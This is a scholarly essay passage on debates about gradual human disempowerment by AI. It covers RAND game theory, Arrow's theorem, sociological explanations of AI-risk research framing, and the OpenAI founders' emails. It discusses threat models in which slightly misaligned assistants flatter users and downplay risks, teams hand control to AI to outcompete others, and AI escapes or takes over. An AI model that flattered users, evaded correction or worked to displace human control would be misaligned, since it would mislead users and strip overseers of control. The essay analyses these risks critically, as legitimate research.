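The reply begins with the point that people would still own the capital. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. If machines take over all the work and income triples, the owners receive 300 and the workers nothing. People as a whole still receive all the income, although most of them have lost theirs. Owners could also have aligned AI systems invest for them, and their spending as consumers would still determine which culture is profitable. On this view, the leaders of the main states and AI companies would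 be especially hard to push aside, because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Kulveit answered that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so the argument about the economy depends on the argument about the state. He also asked whom a government's AI systems would be aligned with. If they serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they do not really make. He compared these officials to British kings, who can no longer freely spend the taxes still collected in their name. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship.

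Another participant pointed out that those kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. This weakens the comparison, because it suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing control and fight back. But Kulveit's question about whom the systems serve does not depend on the comparison. An AI system that faithfully served List and Pettit's committee would act on the committee's settled view, even though most of its members rejected that view.

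Good advice may not help much either. One commenter noted that Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls but either didn't ask or didn't listen. A defender of the paper added that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a century before their AI takes over.

One critic thought that people could safely hand decisions to AI, and that what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits. A defender of the paper replied with a model in which two teams of people use AI systems. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, it will be the one that gave up control.

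The model depends heavily on its rule that only the stronger team survives. If two teams start out equal and staying in charge lowers one team's growth from 10% to 9% a week, the other will be about 1.6 times as powerful after a year. That gap is decisive if the stronger team destroys the weaker one, but a country can survive next to a neighbour 1.6 times as powerful, particularly if it has allies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rightly raises the question of how strong the pressure to compete would be, which nobody in these exchanges measured.

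A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible AI, roughly, lets people correct it and helps them do so. Corrigibility would keep mistakes reversible for whoever has the authority to correct the system, but it would do little for people who never had that authority, such as workers whose employer is content with the results.

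*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to build the strongest version of the case it criticizes. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of others adapt their models for sale. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. No assistant seeks power, but each is slightly misaligned, and the people who insist on truthful assistants become a shrinking minority. Such mild misalignment might not last, however, since AI systems good enough to run an economy might also be good enough to correct it.

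So far the argument is more convincing as a claim that most people would lose power than as a claim that everyone would. Most people would lose wages and political influence as a fairly direct result of machines doing the work, and aligning the machines with their owners would not prevent this. Owners and rulers would lose control too only if competition were very fierce, the machines were somewhat misaligned, or institutions had AI systems that no longer answered to any particular person.

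### Harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a related distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, usually the act of a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who held that an existential catastrophe is by its nature a decisive moment. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, until they pass a critical threshold.

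Her main scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. To see how such harms could add up, suppose a society can withstand any shock up to 50, and each of six harms lowers that limit by 5. The limit falls to 20, so the society can no longer withstand a shock of 30, which it would have survived before. An investigator who looked only at the final shock would miss most of the cause.

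Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, while in *Gradual Disempowerment* the economy and the state may keep working very well but no longer serve people. Neither scenario requires a dominant AI system. But a slow disaster could also come from one system that a whole country relies on, so calling a harm accumulative describes how it develops and leaves open how many agents are involved.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička criticizes both accounts for leaving out opposition. They include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process, and they show society heading for disaster without strikes, new parties or serious conflict. He argues that people respond to what they believe is happening, as customers do in a bank run, so the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives. He also borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology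 as an open door that people may decline to walk through.

Part of this criticism is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that the means of resistance weaken together. But Jedlička is right that people could resist early, while firms and armies still need them, and a general strike would be most effective then. Anyone who forecasts a slow decline has to explain why nobody uses that opportunity. Both accounts give the least detail about Coleman's first step, from conditions to what individuals believe.

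### When the preferences themselves change

In the debate about culture, the critics assumed that consumers with money would get the culture they want. Kulveit objected that economists usually take people's preferences as given, whereas culture largely forms them. If AI systems persuade people to want less control, people who then lose control are getting what they want, and a theory that measures success by satisfied preferences cannot count this as a loss.

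Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attacked that measure in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They reject the assumptions that people approximately maximize a utility function and that a rational agent, human or machine, ought to maximize expected utility. They argue that an AI with a broad range of tasks cannot be aligned to preferences, because preferences change with time and context. They would instead align each system with standards suited to its social role. An AI assistant would have to meet the standards for a good assistant, much as a doctor has duties beyond giving patients whatever they ask for. Because people's interests conflict, these standards would have to respect social, legal and moral norms.

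*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats rationality itself as a norm that some societies happen to have. In this theory, people act by completing patterns, roughly by doing what fits the situation, and their preferences emerge from that process. For example, a traveller might tip a waiter in a town she will never visit again. A rational-choice theorist can explain the tip by adding concern for the waiter to the traveller's utility function. Under the pattern-completion theory, she tips because that is what one does in a restaurant. The paper claims that pattern completion can account for everything that rewards and utilities explain, and more simply.

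But if both theories fit the same behaviour, we can't decide between them by observing the tip. Shah's example of a twitching robot showed that any behaviour fits some utility function, and it may be just as easy to find a pattern that a given behaviour completes. The new theory would gain more support from predicting something that utility theory gets wrong than from being simpler.

Standards for social roles would let a critic object to a flattering assistant even if its users were delighted with it. But in practice, professional bodies, courts, companies and legislatures set and revise those standards. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that such institutions will drift away from human interests once they no longer need people, and their standards could drift with them.

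## Ideas or social position: the rival explanations

Historians of science have argued since the 1930s about how far institutions determine what researchers study. Internalists explain a field's agenda by its theories, problems and methods, while externalists explain it by the social position, interests, funding or culture of its members. People have explained the single-agent framing in both ways, and Andrew Critch has described a cause that fits neither label well.

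### Newton and the needs of England

In 1931 the Soviet physicist Boris Hessen told a congress in London that Isaac Newton's *Principia* grew out of the English economy. Merchants needed to find their position at sea, mine owners to pump out water, and armies to aim their cannon. Hessen matched these needs to the branches of mechanics that Newton worked on. He also tried to explain why Newton left out the law of conservation of energy. In Hessen's view, people had little reason to ask how heat turns into motion until industry began to use steam engines.

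Hessen's argument about energy resembles the claim that early AI-risk writers overlooked institutions because of their social position. Both explain an omission, and an omission usually has several possible causes. Newton's contemporaries also had no good way to measure heat, which might have kept them from finding the law of conservation of energy even if their industries had needed it.

For his 1938 study of science in seventeenth-century England, the American sociologist Robert Merton sorted the research in four years of the Royal Society's minutes and found that more than half was connected with practical needs such as mining, navigation and war. Merton used social causes to explain which problems attracted attention, but did not think they settled whether the answers were correct. Similarly, even if wealthy programmers studied the lone machine because of their background, it might still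 be dangerous.

### Reason for some beliefs, society for others

In the early 1970s the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed that historians first write a "rational reconstruction" of what it was reasonable for scientists to do, in which each problem follows from the theory and its difficulties, and then use social causes to explain whatever is left over. On his account, a good theory comes with a plan for the order in which to tackle problems. Newton started with a single planet circling a fixed sun, then let the sun move as well, added more planets, and finally included the planets' pull on each other. We can understand why he began with one planet without knowing his social position.

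The sociologist David Bloor rejected this division of labour in 1976. Under his symmetry rule, historians should use the same kinds of cause to explain beliefs they consider true and beliefs they consider false. Otherwise their opinion about who was right decides the explanation in advance. A defender of the single-agent framing therefore can't attribute his own side's views to argument and the critics' views to politics, and the critics can't do the reverse. The rule still allows that some beliefs are better than others. Bloor also expected sociologists to apply the rule to themselves.

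By the 1990s many historians had stopped using the labels "internalist" and "externalist". Shapin (1992), in *Discipline and Bounding*, argued that they had dropped the dispute without settling it, and that it had mixed several questions together. One difficulty with the distinction is that people decide what belongs inside a science, and they may do so for social reasons. In their 1985 book on the air pump, Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer described how the early Royal Society, soon after a civil war, kept politics and religion out of its discussions so that its members could agree about experiments. The absence of politics from the society's records is therefore the result of a political arrangement. Schuster (2020), in *Beyond Internalism and Externalism*, also avoids choosing between the two positions, mainly by rethinking what is internal to science.

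In *History of Science and Its Sociological Reconstructions* (1982), Shapin wrote that one can either debate whether a sociology of scientific knowledge is possible or do it, and he had little patience for the debate. Applying this sociology to AI risk means checking the basis for each claim about the field's members.

### The case from social position

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made the best-known externalist claim in the New York Times in 2016. She wrote that the loudest voices warning about superintelligence were affluent white men, and that for them the biggest threat was perhaps an "artificially intelligent apex predator". She argued that people who already faced discrimination had more immediate worries. One of her examples was software that American courts used to predict reoffending, which wrongly marked black defendants as high risk about twice as often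 as white ones.

Her examples are good evidence that AI was already harming people. They don't show why anyone else worried about superintelligence, and she concedes this by writing "perhaps". Most affluent white men in computing ignored the subject, so wealth, race and sex could be at most part of the cause. She was also comparing present harms with future ones, rather than one agent with many.

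The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology companies already behaved this way, pursuing growth at any cost and never asking whether the goal was worth it.

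The machines do resemble companies, and Omohundro had already made that comparison. But anything that single-mindedly maximizes one quantity will look like a company maximizing profit, so the resemblance doesn't show that companies were the model for the machines. Good was a statistician and Bostrom a philosopher, and neither was running a technology company when he described his machine. Bostrom's paperclip machine also has no competitors, which are what company founders worry about most.

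In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized their own field, the study of existential risk. They argued that it relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combined hopes of transforming humanity with a particular view of how much future lives matter, and that the small group who held these views did not represent the people whose future they discussed. They based their argument on the field's texts and did not survey its members. In a forum post about the paper, they reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, for fear that critics would lose their funding. Their account describes one way money could narrow a field, but it comes from two people who did not know whether the fear was justified, and it concerns criticism of leading figures and ideas, not research on many agents.

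In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took a historical approach. They gave the name TESCREAL to a bundle of seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism (which tries to work out how to do the most good). DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal. According to Jaiswal's 2025 summary, also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres traced the ideas back through two waves of eugenics.

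Gebru and Torres's explanation depends heavily on ideas, although people usually group them with the externalists. In an interview that Hendrix (2024) published as *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres said that the profit motive explains most companies almost completely but is at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies. Torres argued that understanding those companies requires knowing what their founders believed about superintelligence. This is partly an insider's account, since Torres had spent ten years in the movement.

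The claim that seven movements form one bundle is also disputed. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. Even a sound history of the bundle would explain why companies try to build very capable machines, but not why people who feared those machines thought mostly about a single machine.

### What the empirical studies examined

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself. They called it an "epistemic community", meaning one that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its activities: forecasting, research, prize competitions, and community-building through forums and career advice. Ahmed said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed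 by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried before his exchange went bankrupt. Many of the people they noticed had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics.

This is a sensible way to find out how a community passes on its ideas. A student who reads *Superintelligence*, joins a forum and then enters a prize competition may read about a lone machine several times before encountering an economist. But the research began in 2022, about twenty years after the Singularity Institute's first papers, so it is better evidence of how the framing lasted than of how it began. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether the practices they describe favour stories about one machine. The same forums also published Critch's production web, which involves many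 AI systems.

Ahmed has since interviewed people who work on alignment, which could reveal more about their motives. The findings were still preliminary when the Science & Justice Research Center (2025) announced a talk on the interviews.

*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how LessWrong users discuss AI risk, reports that 56.5% of the forum's members work in computing, 67.1% are atheists and 63.9% accept consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. These figures support the charge that the community is homogeneous. Programmers may well be inclined to see danger as a fault in a program, but a survey of occupations can't show that this inclination shaped the community's view of AI.

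Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, treat the charge of homogeneity as part of a quarrel between two stereotyped camps. In the stereotype, people who work on alignment are mostly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds who regard the problem as technical. But they are also supposed to believe that geopolitics, economics and game theory put the future partly beyond any developer's control, so even the stereotype includes competition. Bristow and colleagues say only that differences in background "may" partly explain the camps' different values.

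Bloor's rule requires us to examine the critics' circumstances too. The papers by Ahmed's team and by Gebru and Torres appeared in the same special issue of the journal First Monday. Its editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often discouraged contributors from naming power, and that the contributors then reviewed each other's work. This may have protected good papers from hostile reviewers or shielded weak claims from useful criticism. The AI safety field has done something similar on a larger scale. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how its researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

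### The simplest unsolved problem

Internalists can answer that one agent with one principal was the easiest unsolved problem. Critch regretted how long people stayed with it, but he conceded this point in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021). He wrote that any good graduate education in mathematics teaches people to begin with the simplest non-trivial example, and he described MIRI's research agenda as a case of this.

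A commenter under his post thought difficulty was enough to explain the whole pattern. He said almost all research avoids cases with several principals and several agents because they are harder. He pointed out that game theorists have written far more about the prisoner's dilemma than about the stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but anyone who cooperates alone gets nothing. This is a poor example, because both games usually have two players. But he also noted that researchers had not yet agreed on a solution for even a single agent, which would explain why so few had moved on to several.

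Other commenters described a division of labour. One had chosen to specialize in aligning a machine with a single entity and left the rest to people such as the governance researchers at FHI. Another thought both problems were urgent but believed he had something intelligent to say about only one. These accounts of individual choices in 2021 sound honest, but they don't explain why so many people with the same skills had gathered in one place.

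Internalists can add, as Soares and Fallenstein did for MIRI's agenda, that the problem mattered regardless of who held power. That makes control of one machine necessary to every larger plan, and it can be worth developing even if the rest of the plan is missing.

People have also used the single agent as a rough model of the whole world, which is a good first approximation if one machine dominates the way the sun dominates the solar system. Newton could begin with one planet because the sun is about a thousand times as massive as Jupiter, the largest planet, so the planets' effects on each other are only small corrections. If ten machines have roughly equal power, the world is more like ten suns of similar mass, and a theory of one isolated sun would be little help in predicting how they move. The internalist explanation of this second use therefore depends on the belief that one project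 would pull far ahead, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom held and Hanson disputed.

### "Friendly to who?"

Critch wrote that another cause was that, for a time, influential thinkers in the rationality community, the circle around LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, deliberately avoided discussing AI that serves several parties with different interests. They feared that businesses and governments would start worrying about whose values the machines would represent, and might then go to ideological or physical war over it. Critch admitted that he had sometimes kept quiet for this reason too. He thought the caution had made sense while the Institute accounted for a significant share of public discussion about the future of AI.

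As evidence, he quoted a recent remark that Yudkowsky had made in a semi-private group and allowed him to share. Yudkowsky recalled that people thinking about alignment had a vague sense of common purpose before Musk became involved. He called it "a fragile equilibrium" and said he had to defend it whenever somebody asked, "Friendly to who?" He considered Musk partly responsible for smashing it but conceded that it might have had no real chance anyway.

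The stag hunt shows how silence could have helped. Suppose two AI projects must each choose whether to build for everyone or to race for their own side. If both build for everyone, each gets a payoff of 4. A project that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and a project that builds for everyone while its rival races gets nothing. Building for everyone therefore has the higher expected payoff only if a project is more than 75% sure of its rival's good intentions. At 80%, it expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and builds for everyone. If a sceptical question lowers its confidence to 70%, it expects only 2.8 from building for everyone, so it races.

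In the earlier game between two automating firms, each firm did better by automating whatever it believed about its rival, so silence would not have helped. The policy of silence therefore made sense only if AI development was more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, and neither Critch nor Yudkowsky showed that it was. One commenter replied that it had been "blindingly obvious in 1995" that competition would probably decide the outcome, and that trying to hide from this was never an innocent mistake.

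This explanation is hard to classify. It looks internalist because the motive was a theory about how rivals respond to what they hear. But the theory mattered only because its holders believed they had enough influence to start a race, which is a fact about their social position. The explanation also implies that some people kept quiet about many agents because they were thinking about them. Later readers would have found the writing about one machine without learning why writing about many was missing.

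Evidence from the period supports Critch's testimony. Another commenter pointed out that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, from 2004, lists among its aims that people should have no motive to fight over the AI's initial design. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard much the same a year earlier, so he did not invent the motive in hindsight. But the silence was narrower than Critch suggested. Yudkowsky tried to discourage the question of whose values would win, while the Institute's 2010 overview openly warned of an arms race, and Shulman and Armstrong were writing about races by 2011.

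### Habits that outlasted the reason

By 2021 companies and governments were competing openly, and Critch argued that silence no longer served any purpose, since it would not make OpenAI and DeepMind merge. He suggested several reasons why the habit of silence had survived, and said how sure he was of each.

One came from his own experience. As a graduate student between about 2010 and 2013, he often tried to explain that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and other students answered by asking who would get to decide how safe it should be. He thought they were changing the subject. He came to resist such questions, and after he changed his mind around 2015, he met the same resistance in others.

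Another was a general aversion to politics, a suggestion Critch called observation and speculation. Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* begins by warning that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics. The essay does not tell readers to avoid the subject, but Critch thought some had done so because they doubted their ability to stay sensible. He counted 32 well-rated LessWrong posts that cited it, and at least five people he respected had told him that they found it difficult to think about topics on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them. The count shows that the essay was popular and the conversations show that some people avoid disagreement, but neither shows that anyone dropped a research topic as a result.

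He also speculated that MIRI's friends had been too loyal in defending its framing of the problem. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fears of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It was more urgent to convince critics like him that a machine could have the wrong goals at all than to add that people would also disagree about how to use it. This explanation is plausible, but it can't account for anything written before MIRI had such critics.

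### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano answered that the community around LessWrong and effective altruism studied conflict more than most AI researchers did. He estimated that fewer than 2% of papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, were about situations with several AIs. He put the community's share at 10 to 20%, counting topics such as bargaining between AIs and alignment schemes with several principals.

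These are one person's rough estimates, and the two groups differ greatly in size. NeurIPS accepted about 1,900 papers that year, so even 2% would be 38. The comparison also leaves out the large conference that multi-agent systems researchers have of their own. Most of the topics he listed concern how AIs might deal with one another. Researchers could work on these without studying company boards or regulators, so the figures are better evidence that interactions among many agents weren't neglected than that institutions weren't.

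Christiano more usefully distinguished between studying how conflict works, including how it might stop everyone from getting what they want, and working out how to shift the balance of power and then trying to do so. He thought the community did a lot of the first and traditionally avoided the second. He had made the same choice because he preferred to prevent disasters in which nobody gets what they want. He argued that most of Critch's evidence concerned an aversion to taking part in politics. Even Yudkowsky's remark was a complaint about Musk trying to change who held power, not about anyone analysing how power works.

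Critch accepted that the community did better than the average AI researcher, but he was comparing it with the people who would actually shape the future. Those people were highly skilled at shifting the balance of power, and he thought the community tended to look down on that skill. He also suggested that people who are afraid of being manipulated dislike those who manoeuvre for power, and may end up avoiding the whole subject.

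If Christiano was right, researchers already had the mathematics of many agents but lacked studies of particular companies, officials and laws. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for that gap, since describing how a company makes decisions requires no theorem. But Critch also linked disliking political manoeuvres to failing to understand them, which is a guess about psychology that neither man tested.

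### Three waves

In a talk published in 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo explained the gap partly by timing. He divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. From about 2005 to 2013, people at places such as LessWrong and FHI worked out what they thought was going on in the world. The second wave was a period of mobilization, with new funders, the publication of *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI. In the third wave, which includes ChatGPT, government safety summits and the collapse of FTX, the movement began to affect the world on a large scale.

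Ngo thought each wave called for different abilities. The first rewarded people who would follow an unusual idea wherever it led and ignore what others took for granted. Building organizations then required people who could carry out plans. A movement that influences governments needs to understand politics, and Ngo thought this one was better at imagining the distant future than at thinking about the next twenty years of politics. If he is right, its founders may have had little practical reason to study institutions they could not yet affect, and they recruited people like themselves.

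Ngo called his history "very stylized" and the opening dates a little arbitrary, and he offered no data on who joined or why. His account explains well why political skill became more valuable after 2022. It explains the beginning less well, because Hibbard had called the neglect of politics a fundamental error in 2003, two years before Ngo's first wave starts, and Yudkowsky had answered him.

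## Testing the explanations against comparison cases

Yudkowsky and Bostrom reasoned in terms of expected utility and belonged to a small circle of technically minded people who depended on private donors. Their work therefore can't show whether the theory or the social position led them to write about one machine. A better test is to look at people who shared only the theory or only the social position with them.

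### What each explanation predicts

If rational-agent theory produced the single-agent framing, people who used the theory should have written about one machine wherever they worked and whoever paid them. If social position produced the framing, people from the same circle should have written about one machine whatever theory they used. If people were deliberately silent, what they wrote privately should differ from what they published.

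One clear exception refutes the bold form of either claim. The modest forms are that the theory made one agent easier to study, and that a certain background made one machine easier to imagine. These predict only a tendency, so an exception weakens them but doesn't refute them. In the table, "similar" means similar to Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

| Who | Theory | Social position | What they studied or feared | Expected one project to pull far ahead? |
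|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's strategists | Similar: utility and game theory | Different: military funding | Rival states | Not applicable |
| Good | Similar: Bayesian | Different: statistician and codebreaker | Many machines, perhaps merged under the United Nations | Not in his 1965 argument |
| Hutter | Similar: defined AIXI | Different: university computer scientist | A society of competing agents | No |
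| Hibbard | Similar: an agent that learns from rewards | Different: university scientist | Corporations and governments that own AI | No |
| Hanson | Similar: economists' version | Partly similar: economist who shared a blog with Yudkowsky | An economy of competing firms | No |
| Critch | Similar | Similar | Competing firms and their institutions | Not in his production web |
| OpenAI's founders | Partly different: deep learning | Similar: technology circles that read Bostrom | Who would control the first powerful AI | Thought it possible |
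| Bengio and Hinton | Different: neural networks | Different: university machine learning | Machines that escape control, and the companies that build them | Left it open |

Critch is the hardest case for both explanations. According to his biography on GreaterWrong, he has a doctorate in mathematics, traded stocks by algorithm at Jane Street Capital and was a research fellow at MIRI. He had both the theory and the background but still came to work on races between companies and nations. So even the two causes together don't guarantee the single-agent framing.

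### RAND and its rivals

The RAND Corporation, a think tank, began as a research project for the US Air Force after the Second World War. Its analysts used the same utility theory as the later writers on AI, and they combined it with game theory because their main subject was a possible war with the Soviet Union.

RAND's staff were a narrow group. American Heritage describes them as mostly men, cut off from the rest of the world, with a strong esprit de corps. Carol Cohn's essay *Sex and death in the rational world of defense intellectuals* describes a similar world of men discussing nuclear war dispassionately, though she observed it in the 1980s. If a narrow, comfortable and mostly male group tends to imagine danger as a single predator, we would expect RAND's staff to have done so.

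RAND studied conflicts between opponents. *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (Weintraub 2016), a review of recent histories, reports that RAND's mathematicians worked on duels between aircraft, including some with three participants, and on fighters pursuing bombers. *Game Theory* (Kahn and Mann 1957), a section of a planned RAND book on military planning, defines its subject as conflict between participants whose objectives are not identical, and it covers games with more than two players. RAND's Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. *Prisoners of Reason* (Amadae 2015) says that nuclear rivalry was the first concrete problem that game theorists thought the dilemma fit well.

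Flood also looked for such conflicts at home. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues, 2013) describes how in 1952 he offered his three teenage children a babysitting job by reverse auction, in which the lowest bid wins. He allowed them to form a coalition, so they could have agreed on a high price and shared the money. After a week they still had not agreed, and one of them took the job for 90 cents. Flood compared their mistake to that of nations at war that cannot compromise.

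The RAND case therefore refutes the claim that utility theory leads its users to think in terms of a single agent. It also counts against an explanation based only on wealth, sex or isolation. But someone who favors social explanations can point to RAND's sponsor, since an air force with an enemy will pay for research on enemies. *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (Amadae 2018) gives this kind of explanation, arguing that rational choice theory would probably not have won over economists without the military's early support. On this view, the sponsor chose the problem and the theory was flexible enough to fit it.

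### How an opponent can disappear

RAND also provides evidence for the modest claim about theory. Weintraub, following the historian Paul Erickson, reports that RAND's mathematicians gradually turned the theory of two-person games into a theory of optimization. The change was possible because zero-sum two-person games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, are mathematically equivalent to linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within a set of limits.

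Suppose an air force can defend only one of two bases, worth 3 and 1, and the enemy will attack one of them. The air force defends the more valuable base with probability p. On average, it loses 3 × (1 − p) if the enemy attacks that base and p if the enemy attacks the other. The best plan makes the larger of these two losses as small as possible, which happens when they are equal, at p = 3/4. The average loss is then 0.75 whichever base the enemy attacks.

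The planner doesn't have to guess what the enemy thinks, because the problem has only one decision-maker and the enemy appears in it as two limits, much like bad weather for Crusoe. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had meant game theory as an alternative to this kind of optimization, so Weintraub calls the change important and underappreciated.

The method works less well when both sides could gain. In the earlier game between two firms, automating guarantees each firm at least 2, but this calculation doesn't show how they could reach the 3 each would get if both kept their supervisors. Such cases need a theory of trust, bargaining and coalitions. Military planners were interested in these questions, and RAND had good reason to study rivals. Yet by the 1960s it had turned away from games with many players and drifted towards problems that one decision-maker could solve.

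Recht (2026), in *The Irrational Decision*, puts more emphasis on optimization in this history. In his account, mathematicians in the 1940s set out to design computers that could act as ideal rational agents and settled on a definition of rationality that treats every decision as a statistical question of risk. That definition suits a machine facing an uncertain world better than a negotiation.

### Could a country have a utility function?

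RAND's models usually treated each rival state as one player. In the summer of 1948, Olaf Helmer, a philosopher at RAND, asked how a country could have a utility function, as an individual player does. Kenneth Arrow, a young economist visiting RAND, took up the question. *Nuclear Rationality* (Snow, 2025) describes Arrow's assignment as writing a utility function for the Soviet Union.

Arrow's answer became his impossibility theorem. In its standard modern form, it concerns any rule that turns the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into one consistent ranking for the group. The rule has to work whatever the individual rankings are. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

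- If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- No one person's preferences always decide the group's.

The earlier example of the three directors showed that majority preferences can be circular. Arrow proved that every other rule based on rankings also breaks at least one of his conditions. Suppose five officials choose between deterrence, disarmament and attack, and each gives 2 points to a first choice and 1 to a second. Three rank deterrence first, disarmament second and attack last. The other two rank disarmament first, attack second and deterrence last. Disarmament wins with 7 points, against 6 for deterrence and 2 for attack. If those two officials move attack to last place, deterrence becomes their second choice and wins by 8 points to 7. The points system breaks the second condition because the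 winner changes from disarmament to deterrence although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

A group can still act consistently if its members restrict their disagreements, obey a dictator, or can compare how strongly each of them feels. A theorist who gives a state one utility function assumes that one of these conditions, or something like them, holds. People at RAND had therefore identified the problem of treating many people as one principal half a century before MIRI wrote about "operators". Strategists still used the simplification. According to Amadae, a 1977 report by the RAND analyst Jack Snyder identified the American national security state as a quintessential rational actor.

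RAND thus added a second agent without necessarily examining the internal workings of either one. Its example can show only that utility theory lets people study conflict, not that it leads them to study institutions.

### One theory, several politics

The theory also did not determine what RAND's analysts recommended. In *Prisoners of Reason*, Amadae argues that game theory favours preparing to fight and win a nuclear war rather than relying on mutual assured destruction, in which each side keeps its weapons to retaliate if attacked. But the book also reports that Thomas Schelling used a prisoner's dilemma in 1960 to defend mutual assured destruction. At the University of Michigan, Anatol Rapoport used game theory to study how people resolve conflicts and became an opponent of Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known writer on nuclear war. Weintraub adds that several of the Michigan researchers became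 political activists and helped lead a teach-in against the Vietnam War.

Erickson and colleagues likewise deny that these thinkers formed a school. The thinkers shared a belief that rules could capture rationality, the more mechanical the better. Amadae says in *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* that their politics did shape the wider theory, and that the first generation of rational choice theorists, including Arrow, wanted to defend American democracy against Marxist critics.

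Critics of this tradition complain that game theory encourages people to see rivals everywhere. Amadae thinks it spread a model of action best suited to conflict, and Snow calls its world one of fear. Critics of early AI-risk writing make almost the opposite complaint, that its theory left rivals out. Both groups of critics can be right about the people they describe, but then the theory can't explain why some of those people saw rivals everywhere and others left them out.

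RAND still starts from rivalry when it studies AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to build AGI as a series of games, then adds shared risks such as misalignment and misuse, which could give the rivals a reason to cooperate. The firms' game shows how this might work for states. If both states lose 1.5 from the added danger whenever either one races, racing alone brings 2.5 instead of 4. A state that expects its rival to hold back then does better by holding back too, which brings 3. A state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, so the added danger has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. This model treats misalignment as a danger of racing, whereas Bostrom's paperclip story is entirely about misalignment.

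### The OpenAI founders' emails

OpenAI's founders came from circles close to the early AI-risk writers. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both publicly recommended *Superintelligence* before they helped found the company in December 2015. Musk later sued OpenAI, and in November 2024 his lawyers filed many of the founders' emails as exhibits. OpenAI published others itself.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. In 2016 Musk complained that Google's DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it. That September Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, objected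 that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. He wrote that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so they should not create a way for Musk to become the dictator.

These men were rich or well-paid technologists, most of them worried about superintelligence, and they discussed ownership, voting power and character at length. Their background did not stop them from noticing power. But in the emails they say little about workers, voters or regulators, and they describe power mainly as a question of which founder or company would hold it. This view is narrower than Hibbard's, and a social explanation could account for that.

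In the emails, Sutskever and his colleagues also kept part of the single-agent picture. They assumed that one project might get far enough ahead to win, and asked who would own its AI. A dictator who rules through one AI is a concern only if that happens. In January 2016 Sutskever considered a hard takeoff and argued that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware might otherwise use that science.

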